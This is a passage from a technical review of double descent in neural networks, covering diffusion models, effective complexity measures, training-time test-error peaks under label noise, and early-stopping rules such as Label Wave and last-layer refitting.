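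A classifier fits one label per image, whereas a diffusion model gets a new target whenever the program adds fresh noise to an image. To study the threshold, Urfin and colleagues fixed the number of noise patterns per image in advance. With 2,048 images of 1,024 pixels each and eight noise patterns per image, the network had 16.8 million target values to fit. The peak came at roughly that number of parameters.

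Ordinary training draws new noise at every pass, so the number of noise patterns per image equals the number of epochs. Urfin and colleagues put this number at about 2,000 for a well-known diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10. If the same rule held there, the peak would be at around 300 billion parameters. They do not expect the rule to hold in general, but they argue that diffusion models in practical use are far below the threshold, on the part of the curve that rises towards the peak. In the simplified model they solved exactly, this rise begins at a size that depends on the number of images, not the number of noise patterns.

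Past the peak, test loss fell again but levelled off above its first minimum. In supervised learning, both bias and variance typically fall past the threshold, but here only variance fell. Bias kept growing because extra parameters bring the network closer to the exact minimizer of the training objective. That minimizer is the wrong solution because it turns every noisy image back into one of the training images.

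When Urfin and colleagues applied early stopping, taking each network's checkpoint with the lowest test loss, the peak disappeared and the loss fell steadily with size. The same checkpoints still had a peak in Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which measures image quality by comparing the statistics of generated and real images. Urfin and colleagues suspect that choosing the checkpoints by FID would remove this peak. If they are right, both the sweep and the stopping rule should use whichever measure matters for the finished model. The experiments covered a single data set and fairly small networks, so it remains open whether large diffusion models behave the same way.

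### Is parameter count the wrong measure?

All these curves have some count of filters or weights on the horizontal axis, and several researchers think this choice causes the apparent paradox. The count is only a rough guide to what a network can fit. At width 14, the 5-layer CNN has about 76,000 weights, which was roughly enough to fit 50,000 random labels in ten classes, whereas the rule of thumb that Belkin and colleagues used gives 500,000.

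Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023), in *A U-turn on Double Descent*, examined the evidence from models other than neural networks. In their decision tree experiment, Belkin and colleagues first increased the number of parameters by adding leaves to a single tree. Once the tree fit the training data it could grow no further, so they added more trees and averaged the trees' predictions. Adding leaves on its own gives a U-shaped or L-shaped error curve, while adding trees only lowers the error. The double descent appears where the plot switches from adding leaves to adding trees, and Curth and colleagues could move or remove the peak by switching earlier.

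A similar switch occurs in linear regression. With $n$ training samples, the minimum-norm solution past the interpolation threshold still fits only $n$ independent directions, however many features the model has. Adding features changes the directions, usually for the better, but not their number, so it is like giving a model of fixed size better inputs.

Curth and colleagues then replaced the raw count with an effective number of parameters. In all the methods they studied, the prediction at a new input $x$ is a weighted sum of the training labels, with weights $s_1(x), \dots, s_n(x)$. The effective number is

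$$p_{\text{eff}} = n \cdot \mathbb{E}_x\!\left[s_1(x)^2 + \dots + s_n(x)^2\right],$$

where the average runs over test inputs. A method that averages the labels of the $k$ nearest training examples has weights of $1/k$ and so $n/k$ effective parameters. Plotted against $p_{\text{eff}}$, the double-descent curves for trees, boosting (which adds small trees one after another to correct earlier errors) and linear regression folded back into U shapes. Jeffares, Curth and van der Schaar (2024), in *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens*, extended the measure to small neural networks that learned to distinguish cats from dogs. Test error had a peak as the networks got wider, but past the threshold $p_{\text{eff}}$ on test images fell.

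This measure is problematic because it is closely tied to test error. Independent noise of variance $\sigma^2$ in the training labels adds an average variance of $\sigma^2 p_{\text{eff}}/n$ to the predictions. So $p_{\text{eff}}$ is largest where the fit amplifies noise most, which is also where test error peaks. In the regression with 1,000 features, $p_{\text{eff}}$ is about 500 with 500 samples but about 109,000 with 990, although the model has 1,000 weights in both cases.

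Allerbo and Schön (2026), in *A Rigorous, Tractable Measure of Model Complexity*, make this criticism and argue that such a measure rules out double descent by construction. Their alternative compares the feature vectors $\varphi(x)$ and $\varphi(x')$ that a model assigns to two random inputs:

$$\text{complexity} = 1 - \mathbb{E}_{x,x'}\!\left[\cos^2 \angle\big(\varphi(x), \varphi(x')\big)\right].$$

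The model's complexity is close to 0 when the feature vectors of different inputs are nearly parallel, because the model then has little freedom to treat those inputs differently, and close to 1 when the vectors are nearly at right angles. For neural networks, Allerbo and Schön use the gradient of the output with respect to the weights as the feature vector. Because this gradient changes during training, they average the complexity over the run, giving more weight to steps that reduced the training loss more.

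Allerbo and Schön then repeated the experiments of Belkin and colleagues. Under the new measure, random forests and linear models built on random waves kept their second descent, which is good evidence that double descent is more than an artefact of counting parameters. Neural networks and boosted trees lost their second descent, because their complexity eventually fell as they got larger. Allerbo and Schön also found a problem with the original neural network curve on MNIST. Belkin and colleagues had started each small network from the trained weights of a slightly smaller one, but started large networks from random weights, and the second descent began exactly at that change. When Allerbo and Schön started every network from random weights on CIFAR images, they still found double descent in width.

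Wilson reaches a similar conclusion about neural networks using effective dimensionality, which is roughly the number of directions in weight space that the data determine. For ResNet18s on CIFAR-100, it rises with width up to the threshold and then falls. Curth and colleagues object that this measure does not fall past the threshold in linear regression and so cannot explain the peak there, whereas Wilson argues that the explanation also covers linear models. By all three measures, though, wider neural networks past the threshold learn simpler functions or use less complex features, so the second descent looks less like a case of complexity becoming harmless. But practitioners choose a network's width, not its effective complexity, and plotting the error against effective complexity does not change the error at each width.

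The objection that double descent doesn't matter in practice is harder to dismiss. Jeffares and van der Schaar argue that explaining a phenomenon with no practical consequences may be no more useful than solving a puzzle, and they note that studies of how vision transformers and language models improve with scale generally do not show double descent. The 2019 experiments used very long training runs, and many used deliberately corrupted labels. Still, the ResNet18s trained on CIFAR-100 showed the peak with clean labels, data augmentation and the best possible stopping point. People who have to keep a network small, for instance to fit it on a phone, are probably the most likely to encounter the peak, because a standard ResNet18 is already far past the threshold and a much narrower one may not be.

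## One image classifier trained for thousands of epochs: when to stop

A width sweep uses only one checkpoint from each training run. But test error can also peak within a single run, and whoever trains the network then has to choose between stopping at the low point before the peak and training on to a possibly lower one after it.

### Three shapes of training curve

Nakkiran and colleagues trained ResNet18s of different widths on CIFAR-10 with 20% label noise for up to 4,000 epochs. The test error of small networks fell throughout training. In medium-sized networks, test error fell and then rose, so their best checkpoint came partway through the run. In large networks, test error fell to a first minimum, rose to a peak and then fell again.

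EMC can explain all three shapes because it grows during training. A small network never comes close to fitting all 50,000 training images, so further training keeps helping. A medium-sized network only just fits them by the end of training, so its run ends near the peak. A large network fits them partway through and continues into the overparameterized regime. If so, some U-shaped curves may be double-descent curves from runs that stopped before the second descent.

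Diffusion models have the same three kinds of curve. In *Double Descent and Malign Overfitting in Diffusion Models*, the test loss of the narrowest networks fell until training ended. At widths of 16 to 64 it fell and then rose, and at widths of 96 or more it fell, rose and fell again, with a steeper second descent in wider networks. In both of these groups, the loss reached its first minimum after about 10,000 training steps and then rose along nearly the same curve. In diffusion models, at least, the rise in loss therefore does not show whether the loss will fall again.

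### How noise and width decide which minimum is lower

Stephenson and Lee measured when the peak appears and whether the model is better before or after it. They trained ResNet18s of widths 4, 32, 64 and 92 on CIFAR-10, with label noise from 0 to 10%. They averaged ten runs for each combination, varying the starting weights and which images had wrong labels. They left out CIFAR-100 because its original labels are wrong or ambiguous much more often than CIFAR-10's, which would have hidden the effect of adding a few per cent of noise.

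With clean labels, test error fell throughout training at every width. The networks of width 4 and 32 had little or no peak at any noise level. At widths 64 and 92, a small peak appeared at 2.5% noise, but it was no larger than the random jitter between epochs. Above 2.5%, the peak was pronounced.

Test error was lowest at the end of training with 2.5 to 5% noise at width 64, and with 2.5 to 7.5% noise at width 92. With 10% noise, test error still fell a second time at both widths but stayed above its first minimum.

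More label noise favours the first minimum because it harms a fully trained network far more than one that has trained briefly. In *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, Baygorrea and Gomes (2026) trained a small network on MNIST. When they raised the noise from 20 to 40%, the network's best test accuracy during the run fell from 97.3 to 96.5%, while its final accuracy fell from 85.5 to 65.9%. The network had memorized almost none of the wrong labels at its best epoch, but about 98% of them by the end of training.

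*On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* (2025) reports a similar sequence on CIFAR-10. Training accuracy on the mislabelled images, measured against their wrong labels, first falls and later climbs to 100%. In the paper's theoretical model, it helps to stop during the early stage, before the network has learned more from the noise in those images than from the signal.

The exact boundaries Stephenson and Lee found are probably specific to their setup. They took their training settings from the 2019 experiments to make comparison easier, but later found those settings suboptimal. Only two of the widths they tested had a clear peak, which is weak evidence for a general effect of width on the choice of minimum.

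*Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) offers some support for the absence of a peak with clean labels. Validation accuracy on clean data rose steadily after the network had memorized its training set. But a peak can also appear without deliberately corrupted labels. *Double Descent and Overparameterization in Particle Physics Data* (2025) describes large networks that sorted simulated collider events into four classes. Test loss had a peak during training on 7 million events in their natural, very unequal class proportions, but not on 800,000 events with equal classes. Class imbalance may be the cause, as the paper suggests, but the two data sets also differed almost ninefold in size.

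### Four cases

Stephenson and Lee distinguish four cases, according to whether a peak appears and whether stopping early helps. The table adds what each case means for a patience rule.

| Peak during training? | Lowest test error | Example | Effect of a patience rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | At the end | ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 with clean labels | Saves time, at little cost if the remaining gains are small |
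| No | Partway through, after which error rises and stays high | Medium-sized networks with 20% noise in the 2019 study | Stops near the best epoch |
| Yes | At the end | Width 64 with 2.5–5% noise; width 92 with 2.5–7.5% | Stops too soon unless the patience is very long |
| Yes | At the first minimum | Widths 64 and 92 with 10% noise | Stops near the best epoch |

A patience rule fails badly only in the third case. Stephenson and Lee inferred this failure from the shape of their curves and did not test a patience rule.

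They also solved a linear model in which all four cases occur. If training stops at the first minimum in the error, the resulting error jumps at the noise level where the peak first appears. Just below that level, the only minimum is at the end of training. Just above it, a slight bump creates an earlier minimum, and stopping there loses everything the model would have learned afterwards. A patience rule can continue training through a short bump, so the jump should be less abrupt in practice. But the rule depends only on the number of epochs without improvement, not on how far the error has risen, so a long peak can end a run even if it is shallow.

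Using the table requires a rough idea of how many labels are wrong. Checking 400 randomly chosen labels by hand estimates an error rate of 5% to within about two percentage points, which is enough to tell it from 10%. The table's boundaries come from randomly assigned errors, but human annotators tend to confuse classes that look alike.

### Stopping rules under heavier noise

Most recent tests of stopping rules use much more noise than Stephenson and Lee did, and in most of them training should stop at the first minimum. In *Early Stopping Against Label Noise Without Validation Data*, Yuan, Feng and Liu (2025) propose a rule called Label Wave, which needs no validation set. After each epoch, it counts the training images whose predicted class has changed since the previous epoch. It averages this count over the last few epochs and stops training at the first minimum of the average.

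The count falls while the network is learning general patterns. It rises when the network begins to fit wrong labels, because this also unsettles its predictions for correctly labelled images. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with 40% noise, test error reached its minimum at about the same epoch as the count. Afterwards, the network no longer classified more than half of the correctly labelled training images consistently over eight epochs.

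At that noise level, Label Wave reached a test accuracy of 81.6%, against 81.8% at the best epoch of the run. Choosing the epoch with a validation set gave 80.3% with 5% of the training images held out and 77.4% with 30% held out. Across several data sets, architectures and noise levels from 10 to 80%, Label Wave came within one percentage point of the best epoch's accuracy.

Label Wave looks for the first minimum, so it will miss a second, lower one. Yuan and colleagues say it does not apply when there is very little or no label noise, because test error then often keeps falling. Stephenson and Lee's third case, where the end of training is best, also occurs at fairly low noise. Label Wave is therefore little help to a practitioner with 5% wrong labels.

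Baygorrea and Gomes compared Label Wave with other stopping rules in November 2026. They trained a plain fully connected network on MNIST for 200 epochs, ten times at each noise level, and replaced every selected label with a wrong one. The table shows how many percentage points of test accuracy each rule lost relative to the best epoch.

| Rule | No noise | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
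| Train for all 200 epochs | 0.2 | 12.0 | 30.8 | 52.0 | 66.3 |
| Stop when the loss levels off | 0.8 | 12.1 | 28.9 | 50.2 | 65.1 |
| Validation on 5,000 noisy labels | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Label Wave, best version | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.1 |

Waiting for the loss to level off was almost as bad as training to the end. Validation worked well even though its labels were as noisy as the training labels, as expected from the earlier formula for measured error rates. It also did about as well as Label Wave, whereas Yuan and colleagues found Label Wave better. One likely reason for the difference is that Baygorrea and Gomes took their validation images from the test collection, so validation did not shrink the training set. At least part of the advantage Yuan and colleagues found probably came from Label Wave's extra training images.

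Test accuracy never recovered from its fall, so these results don't test the choice between two minima. With Adam at a constant learning rate, the noisy runs did not quite fit their training sets, so a recovery might have come later. With SGD, all the noisy runs fit their training sets, typically around epoch 120, but their test accuracy still ended an average of 39.8 points below its peak across noise levels from 20 to 80%. Passing the interpolation threshold was evidently not enough to produce a useful second descent in the remaining 80 or so epochs.

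### Deep networks that gain little from stopping

In large, deep networks, early stopping may not be worthwhile even when label noise is heavy. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs. Their training set had 5,600 correctly labelled images of cats and dogs from CIFAR-10, plus 1,400 images of cars labelled "cat" or "dog" at random. They tracked test error on new images of cats and dogs for 1,500 epochs.

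In shallow networks and networks whose features stayed fixed, test error fell and then rose as the network memorized the cars. In the larger, deeper networks, test error reached its minimum only after the network had fitted every random label, and then hardly rose. The result held when Boncoraglio and Zdeborová used a more common training recipe with cross-entropy, data augmentation and a decaying learning rate, and trained most networks for 2,000 epochs. It also held in shorter runs with a residual network, with random labels on up to 80% of the training images.

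This seems to contradict the Label Wave experiments, in which a ResNet-18 got worse after its first minimum. The kind of noise may explain much of the difference. The cars never appear in the test set, and a network that can recognize a car can memorize its label without changing how it separates cats from dogs. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová therefore repeated the experiment with random labels on a fifth of the cats and dogs themselves. Under the more usual recipe, all five architectures stayed close to their lowest test error. Under the simpler one, test error rose visibly for some deep networks, though less than for the shallow networks. With only two classes, half of the random labels are correct by chance, so about 10% of the labels were wrong, compared with the 40% noise in the main Label Wave experiments. The results are good evidence that depth reduces the need for early stopping, but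 they do not show that a deep network with ten classes and 40% wrong labels can safely train to the end.

Boncoraglio and Zdeborová also found an exact condition for when stopping helps in a simpler setting. They studied kernel methods, which predict from fixed measures of similarity between inputs, in the limit of many samples and many input dimensions. A share $\varepsilon$ of the labels is random, and the rest follow a linear rule. Let $\mu_1^2$ be the strength of the kernel's linear part, which can learn the rule, and $\mu_\star^2$ the strength of the remainder, which lets the kernel fit individual random labels. Early stopping lowers the test error if and only if

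$$\frac{\mu_1}{\mu_\star} > \left(\frac{\pi}{2(1-\varepsilon)^2} - 1\right)^{-1/2}.$$

The right-hand side is 1.03 with 10% random labels, 0.83 with 20% and 0.44 with 50%, so more kernels benefit from early stopping as noise increases. The number of samples does not affect the condition. The formulas suggest why the condition takes this form. In a fully trained kernel, the nonlinear part acts on the linear part like a ridge penalty of size $\mu_\star^2/\mu_1^2$. If this built-in penalty is at least as large as the ideal one, stopping early can only raise the test error. When the two are exactly equal, the fully trained kernel has a lower test error than any kernel in the family at any earlier time. Nobody has yet shown that deep networks acquire a similar built-in penalty as they learn their features.

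For models with fixed features, one can estimate whether to stop without completing the run. *A Data-dependent Early Stopping Rule using Rademacher Complexity with L1-norm* (2026) adds a complexity term to the training loss and stops near the first local minimum of the sum. Because the final weights have a closed form, the paper also gives a formula for the sum after infinitely long training. If the sum is lower at the stopping point, stopping was worthwhile; otherwise, continuing may be better. An ordinary deep network has no such formula for its final weights, so one has to complete the run to learn how it ends.

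### Patience or saved checkpoints

Completing the run and then choosing the checkpoint with the lowest validation error works in all four cases. The candidates include the checkpoint that a patience rule would have returned, so the chosen checkpoint never has a higher validation error than that one.

A complete run takes more computing time than a run stopped by a patience rule. If the first minimum comes at epoch $a$ and the patience is $P$, the patience rule stops training after $a + P$ epochs, while a complete run lasts $T$ epochs. If $a$ and $P$ are both 20 and $T$ is 4,000, the complete run takes 100 times as long. At the speed of Cheng and Spiegel's slowest runs, that would be about 8 hours instead of about 5 minutes.

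Storage is a smaller problem. A program that keeps only the best checkpoint so far needs room for one extra copy of the weights, about 45 megabytes for a ResNet18 of standard width. Saving all 4,000 checkpoints would take about 180 gigabytes but is rarely necessary. Test error usually changes quickly at first and slowly later, so a few dozen checkpoints, closely spaced early in the run and further apart later, should capture both minima.

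Whether a long run is worth the compute depends on the network and the share of wrong labels. With a small or shallow network and 20% or more wrong labels, the first minimum in validation error is very likely the lowest, and a patience rule finds it with a fraction of the compute. With a wide network and a few per cent of wrong labels, the long run is more likely to reach a lower error. Someone who plans to train many similar networks can complete one long run as a pilot. If its validation error never drops below the first minimum, a short patience is probably safe for the others.

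There are also ways to make the long run cheaper. Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Instance-dependent Early Stopping*, stop training on individual images once the network has mastered them. If $L_i(t)$ is the loss on image $i$ at epoch $t$, an image counts as mastered when

$$|L_i(t) - 2L_i(t-1) + L_i(t-2)| < \delta$$

for a small threshold $\delta$, meaning that its loss has stopped speeding up or slowing down. The program still computes the loss on every image, but it skips the backward pass, which works out how to change the weights, for those that the network has mastered. In tests on CIFAR and on ImageNet, this removed 10 to 50% of the backward passes without lowering accuracy. A backward pass takes roughly twice as much computation as a forward pass, so the saving is at most about a third of the total. Most of it comes late in training, which is also where a complete run spends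 most of its time.

Even after a complete run, choosing a single checkpoint may waste some of what the network learned. *Forget Me Not* (2025) compares the checkpoint at epoch $e$ with the final one. Let $F_e$ be the share of test examples that the network classified correctly at epoch $e$ but gets wrong at the end, and $L_e$ the share that it got wrong at epoch $e$ but classifies correctly at the end. Then

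$$\text{final accuracy} - \text{accuracy at epoch } e = L_e - F_e.$$

If both shares are 5%, the two checkpoints are equally accurate, yet they disagree on at least 10% of the examples. With 5,000 validation images, the measured difference in accuracy would have a standard error of about 0.45 percentage points, so a small difference between the two minima is weak evidence that one checkpoint is better. In the paper's results, the examples a network learns during the second descent often differ from those it forgot as its error rose to the peak. Averaging the two checkpoints' predictions could therefore be more accurate than using either alone, but each prediction would require running two networks.

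## Two features learned at different speeds: what causes the training-time peak

In the EMC account, test error peaks during training because EMC grows past the number of training examples. Heckel and Yilmaz argued instead in 2020 that a model learns different features, or different layers, at different speeds, and that each has its own U-shaped error curve. If the curves reach their lowest points at different times, their sum can fall, rise and fall again. If this explanation is right, matching the speeds should remove the peak.

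### A sum of U-shaped curves

Heckel and Yilmaz start with linear regression on far more samples than features, so the model never comes close to fitting its noisy labels exactly. The features are independent. Feature $i$ has scale $s_i$ (its standard deviation) and true weight $b_i$, and the label noise has variance $\sigma^2$. Gradient descent starts from zero weights and uses step size $\gamma_i$ for feature $i$. After $t$ steps, the share of the weight still to be learned is

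$$q_i(t) = (1 - \gamma_i s_i^2)^t.$$

Each step multiplies this share by a fixed factor below one. The factor is smaller for features with a larger scale, so the model learns those features sooner.

As in the regression with 1,000 features, the fitted weight after $t$ steps is $(1-q_i)(b_i + e_i)$, where $e_i$ is the error that noise leaves at the end of training. Here its variance is about $\sigma^2/(n s_i^2)$. Squaring the distance from $b_i$, averaging over the noise and multiplying by $s_i^2$ gives the feature's contribution to the test error:

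$$U_i(t) = s_i^2 b_i^2\, q_i^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}(1-q_i)^2.$$

The first term is signal the model has yet to learn, and it falls to zero during training. The second is fitted noise, which rises from zero to $\sigma^2/n$. Total test error is approximately $\sigma^2 + U_1(t) + \dots + U_d(t)$. This formula slightly underestimated the error in simulations with 700 features and 4,200 samples, and was closer with 7,000 samples.

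Each $U_i$ has a single minimum, whose value is

$$\frac{s_i^2 b_i^2\,\sigma^2/n}{s_i^2 b_i^2 + \sigma^2/n}.$$

The step size does not appear in this expression. It determines when a feature reaches its minimum but not how low the minimum is.

### Two features, worked through

In the example that Heckel and Yilmaz plot, the first feature has scale 1 and weight 1.5, and the second has scale 0.15 and weight 10. Scale times weight is 1.5 for both, so each feature contributes 2.25 to the variance of the labels. But with a step size of 0.05, each step closes 5% of the remaining gap for the first feature and 0.11% for the second, so the second is learned about 44 times more slowly.

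The example doesn't specify $\sigma^2/n$. Setting it to 2.25 makes each feature's fitted noise eventually add as much error as learning the feature removes. The table leaves out the constant $\sigma^2$.

| Step | First feature | Second feature | Sum | Sum with matched speeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.25 | 2.25 | 4.50 | 4.50 |
| 14 | 1.13 | 2.18 | 3.31 | 2.25 |
| 80 | 2.18 | 1.90 | 4.07 | 4.35 |
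| 616 | 2.25 | 1.13 | 3.38 | 4.50 |
| 5,000 | 2.25 | 2.23 | 4.48 | 4.50 |

By step 14 the model has learned half of the first weight and almost nothing of the second. Over about the next 65 steps it overfits the first feature faster than it learns the second, so the error rises. Around step 80 it has almost finished overfitting the first feature, so learning the second lowers the error until step 616. After that the model overfits the second feature too, and the error climbs back towards 4.5. The usual double-descent curve does not have this last rise.

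Raising the second feature's step size from 0.05 to about 2.22 makes the two features learn at the same speed. Both curves then reach their minimum near step 14, and the lowest error falls by about a third, from 3.31 to 2.25. With equal step sizes, no stopping time could reach this error, because at every step the model has either learned too little of the second feature or overfitted the first. Slowing the first feature instead would also lower the error to 2.25, but only after 616 steps. The matched model overfits quickly, so stopping on time matters more, but its error has only one minimum for a patience rule to find.

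When features differ in how much signal they carry, equal speeds are no longer ideal. Heckel and Yilmaz proved that, for a chosen stopping step $t$, the best step sizes are

$$\gamma_i = \frac{1}{s_i^2}\left(1 - \left(\frac{\sigma^2/n}{s_i^2b_i^2 + \sigma^2/n}\right)^{1/t}\right).$$

This formula needs the true weights, which nobody has before training, so they suggest tuning the step sizes like any other setting.

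The amount of noise affects whether these two features produce a peak and which minimum is lower. If $\sigma^2/n$ is below about 0.73, the formula gives no peak, because the second feature improves faster than the first one overfits. Between 0.73 and about 2.2, there is a peak and the second minimum is lower. Above 2.2, the first minimum is lower. As label noise increased, Stephenson and Lee's ResNet18s went through these three stages in the same order.

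The noise in this small example is unrealistically heavy. With 100 samples, $\sigma^2/n = 2.25$ means a noise variance of 225, which is 50 times the variance of the signal. A peak needs heavy noise here because two weights can overfit only a little. A model with more features can overfit more, so less noise is enough. For the simulation with 700 features and 4,200 samples, in which six in seven features had the larger scale, the formula gives a peak once the noise variance exceeds roughly half that of the signal.

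### Slow features that escape the noise

Deep networks with a training-time peak usually finish training during the second descent, with no further rise in error. A long enough run might show one, but Stephenson and Lee offer a different explanation. In their linear model, noise affects only the directions along which the inputs vary most, which training learns first. The slow directions carry signal and no noise, so learning them late can only reduce the error. If noise affected only the first feature in the example above, the error would still dip to 3.31 and peak at about 4.06, but it would then fall steadily to 2.25.

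Stephenson and Lee chose this pattern of noise because it produces the peak, and they leave open which pattern best describes wrong labels in a deep network. They tested whether slowly learned, informative features cause the peak. They reduced the CIFAR-10 training images, which have 3,072 pixel values each, to their 100 largest principal components, the directions along which the images vary most. These components hold 90% of the variance and mostly describe large-scale patterns. A ResNet18 trained on the reduced images with noisy labels no longer had a peak, although it could still fit the training set. Its test error was also considerably worse, perhaps partly because the test images were not reduced in the same way.

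*Multi-scale Feature Learning Dynamics* (2021) also traces the peak to features that a model learns at different scales. *Towards Understanding Epoch-wise Double descent in Two-layer Linear Neural Networks* (2024) extends the analysis to two-layer linear networks, where the peak also depends on the singular values of the covariance between inputs and outputs and can arise in a way that is impossible with a single layer.

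*A Dynamic View of the Double Descent* (Borkar, 2025) gives a more general argument that does not involve features. Suppose the loss depends strongly on one group of weights and weakly on a second group. Gradient descent adjusts the first group early, which produces the first descent, and the second group much later, which produces the second descent. Between the descents, the steps in both groups are similar in size and the path zigzags across a narrow valley. Borkar argues that the error from this zigzag grows in proportion to the number of steps, whereas the error from random noise grows only with the square root of that number. The two descents follow from established theorems, but the argument for the rise between them is qualitative. It also concerns the loss that training minimizes, so it does not explain why test error would rise while training error keeps falling.

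### Layers that learn at different speeds

In a neural network, step sizes apply to weights, not features, so Heckel and Yilmaz looked for layers that learn at different speeds. They first trained a two-layer network on data from a linear model without label noise. When both layers had the same step size and the same scale of starting weights, test error fell, rose and fell again. Making the second layer's step size 80 times smaller removed the peak and lowered the best test error. Making the first layer's starting weights smaller also removed the peak.

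They also proved a bound on this network's test error that has the same form as the regression formula, a sum of many trade-offs between unlearned signal and fitted noise. The experiments are better evidence than this bound, because the theorem requires a width that grows with the tenth power of the number of samples, far beyond any real network. The bound also only limits the error from above, so it can dip twice even if the error does not.

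For image classifiers they relied on experiments rather than theory, using CIFAR-10 with 20% label noise. In the 5-layer CNN, they computed how strongly each prediction responds to small changes in each weight at the start of training. The combinations of weights with the strongest effect, which training learns fastest, lay mostly in the final layer. A smaller step size for that layer removed the peak and gave a lower minimum test error than standard training. In a ResNet18, a smaller step size for the later half of the layers also removed the peak.

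Stephenson and Lee skipped to the end of the last layer's training instead of slowing it down. After a given number of epochs, they froze the earlier layers of a ResNet18 and replaced the last layer's weights with an approximation of the values that training would eventually reach. They computed this approximation as a least-squares fit to the training labels. With ten classes, the target is 9 for the labelled class and −1 for each of the others.

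Solving for the last layer removed the peak at every noise level tested, from 0 to 40%, in averages over ten runs. With noisy labels, it also gave a lower test error than standard training, because the second descent in standard training is very slow. With clean labels, the two methods performed equally well.

In the two-feature example, slowing a layer down and finishing it at once both remove the peak. If the model fitted the first feature completely from the start, that feature would contribute a constant 2.25, and the total would fall smoothly from 4.5 to 3.38 at step 616. The peak occurs because one part of the model overfits while another still has much to learn. Finishing one feature early gives a much higher error in this example than matching the two features' learning speeds. Nobody seems to have compared the two remedies directly in deep networks.

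The two papers disagree about which layers learn slowly. Heckel and Yilmaz found that later layers learn faster, but Stephenson and Lee cite earlier work in which the early layers settle quickly and the final ones keep memorizing noise. Both could be true at different stages of training, since a layer that learns quickly at first can still be the last to finish.

Solving for the last layer's weights directly is easier to try than changing the layers' step sizes, because it works on saved checkpoints and needs no new training run. A standard ResNet18 passes 512 numbers per image to its last layer, so the fit takes one forward pass over the training set and the solution of a small linear system. Validation errors measured this way should have no peak that could make a patience rule stop training too early. Changing the step sizes requires retraining, and the ratio between them also has to be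 tuned.

### Does effective model complexity explain the peak?

Stephenson and Lee say their last-layer procedure is, strictly speaking, a counterexample to the EMC hypothesis, because the number of samples it can fit passes the size of the training set without a peak in test error. They add that the hypothesis suggests a peak at every noise level, but their networks had none with clean labels.

These results count against the common, looser reading of the hypothesis, on which test error peaks whenever EMC passes $n$. They do not contradict the hypothesis as worded, which allows a peak near the threshold but does not require one. Because it allows either outcome, the hypothesis as worded does not explain why a peak occurs there.

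Only a rise in test error far from the interpolation threshold would contradict the hypothesis. The two-feature regression has such a rise between steps 14 and 80. It has two weights and can fit at most two noisy labels, so its EMC stays at about 2 however long it trains, while $n$ can be in the thousands. This is not a formal counterexample, because the hypothesis covers only neural networks, but it shows that a training-time peak does not need an interpolation threshold.

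Heckel and Yilmaz also argue from bias and variance. As models grow, variance typically rises to a peak and then falls. In their 5-layer CNN, variance kept rising throughout training, while bias fell, rose and fell again. (One sentence in their appendix swaps the two curves, but the main text and figure caption both support this version.) If this is right, bias and variance contribute differently to the training-time peak than to the model-size peak, which is hard to reconcile with an account that treats the two peaks as the same phenomenon.

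Some evidence still favours EMC. In the 2019 experiments, test error peaked at about the time training error reached zero. EMC would explain this timing, while a sum of U-shaped curves could peak at any time. Even in the linear model of Stephenson and Lee, the training-time peak occurs only when the number of features is close to the number of samples. Differences in learning speed also don't explain the peaks in model size and sample count, and Heckel and Yilmaz regard the model-size peak as a separate phenomenon.

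The two accounts may partly describe the same event. In the regression example, the error peaks when the model has almost finished fitting noise through the fast feature. If a deep network learns general patterns first and wrong labels later, it finishes fitting noise at about the time its training error reaches zero, which is also when EMC passes $n$. The different speeds would then cause the peak, and EMC would roughly indicate when to expect it. In the experiments, changing the speeds removes the peak, which favours this explanation.

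*Deep Exploration of Epoch-wise Double Descent in Noisy Data* (Kubo, Uda and Iida, January 2026) illustrates both sides. The study used three fully connected networks, trained on CIFAR-10 with 30% wrong labels. They had two, four and six hidden layers and roughly 4, 9 and 14 million weights. In the largest, test loss began its second descent at around epoch 7,000, once the network fitted both the correct and the wrong labels well, which is the order EMC predicts.

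But the two smaller networks eventually fitted the training set equally well, and neither had a second descent, although they trained for a million epochs, ten times as long as the largest. Test loss rose in the smallest network and did not recover, and it never rose in the middle one. Fitting every label is apparently not enough to produce a second descent. A defender of EMC could reply that the smaller networks were only just past the threshold, but this is hard to check because measuring EMC would require training the same networks on many larger data sets.

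### What changes inside the network

Two studies from 2026 examined what happens inside a network while test error rises and falls. *Two Speeds of Learning* divides a ResNet18 into an encoder, which turns an image into 512 numbers, and a readout, the last layer, which turns those numbers into a class. The researchers trained the networks on CIFAR-10 for 4,000 epochs with 0, 10 or 20% label noise. At 200 checkpoints, they froze the encoder and trained a new readout on it with strong weight decay. If the new readout does better than the network's own, the encoder contains useful information that the original readout doesn't use.

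With noisy labels, the fresh readout was more accurate than the network's own when scored on the correct labels, which fits the success of the solved last layer. While test accuracy was falling, however, the fresh readout stopped improving, and the classes became harder to separate in the encoder's output, as measured by a rise in the critical dimension. This is roughly the smallest number of random dimensions onto which one can project the encoder's output and still separate the classes with a straight boundary. A poor last layer is therefore only part of the cause, because the early layers also got worse during this phase.

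During the recovery, the wrong labels increasingly dominated the updates to the readout even as test accuracy improved, which makes the recovery harder to understand. *Two Speeds of Learning* concludes that the whole pattern is an artefact of training with corrupted labels, since both the peak and these warning signs disappeared with clean labels. This seems fair for CIFAR-10, but the collider data may be an exception.

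Kubo and colleagues offer a possible explanation for the recovery. For each class, they compared the average activity of hidden layers on correctly labelled and mislabelled training images. The two averages were nearly identical early in training. In the largest network, they diverged from about epoch 1,000, most strongly in the layers near the output. Activity for correctly classified test images resembled that for correctly labelled training images, while activity for misclassified test images resembled that for mislabelled ones. The network had apparently begun to process correctly labelled and mislabelled images along different paths, which would let it memorize wrong labels with less harm to its other predictions.

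This separation started thousands of epochs before the second descent, and the middle-sized network separated the two groups just as well without a second descent, so something else must contribute. Kubo and colleagues point to a single neuron in the second hidden layer of the largest network. Its activity started growing at about the epoch when test loss began to fall, and reached more than ten times the typical level in its layer. The size of its response depended on what the image showed, not on its assigned label. They suggest that such neurons compress the general patterns into a small part of the network and leave the rest free to memorize wrong labels.

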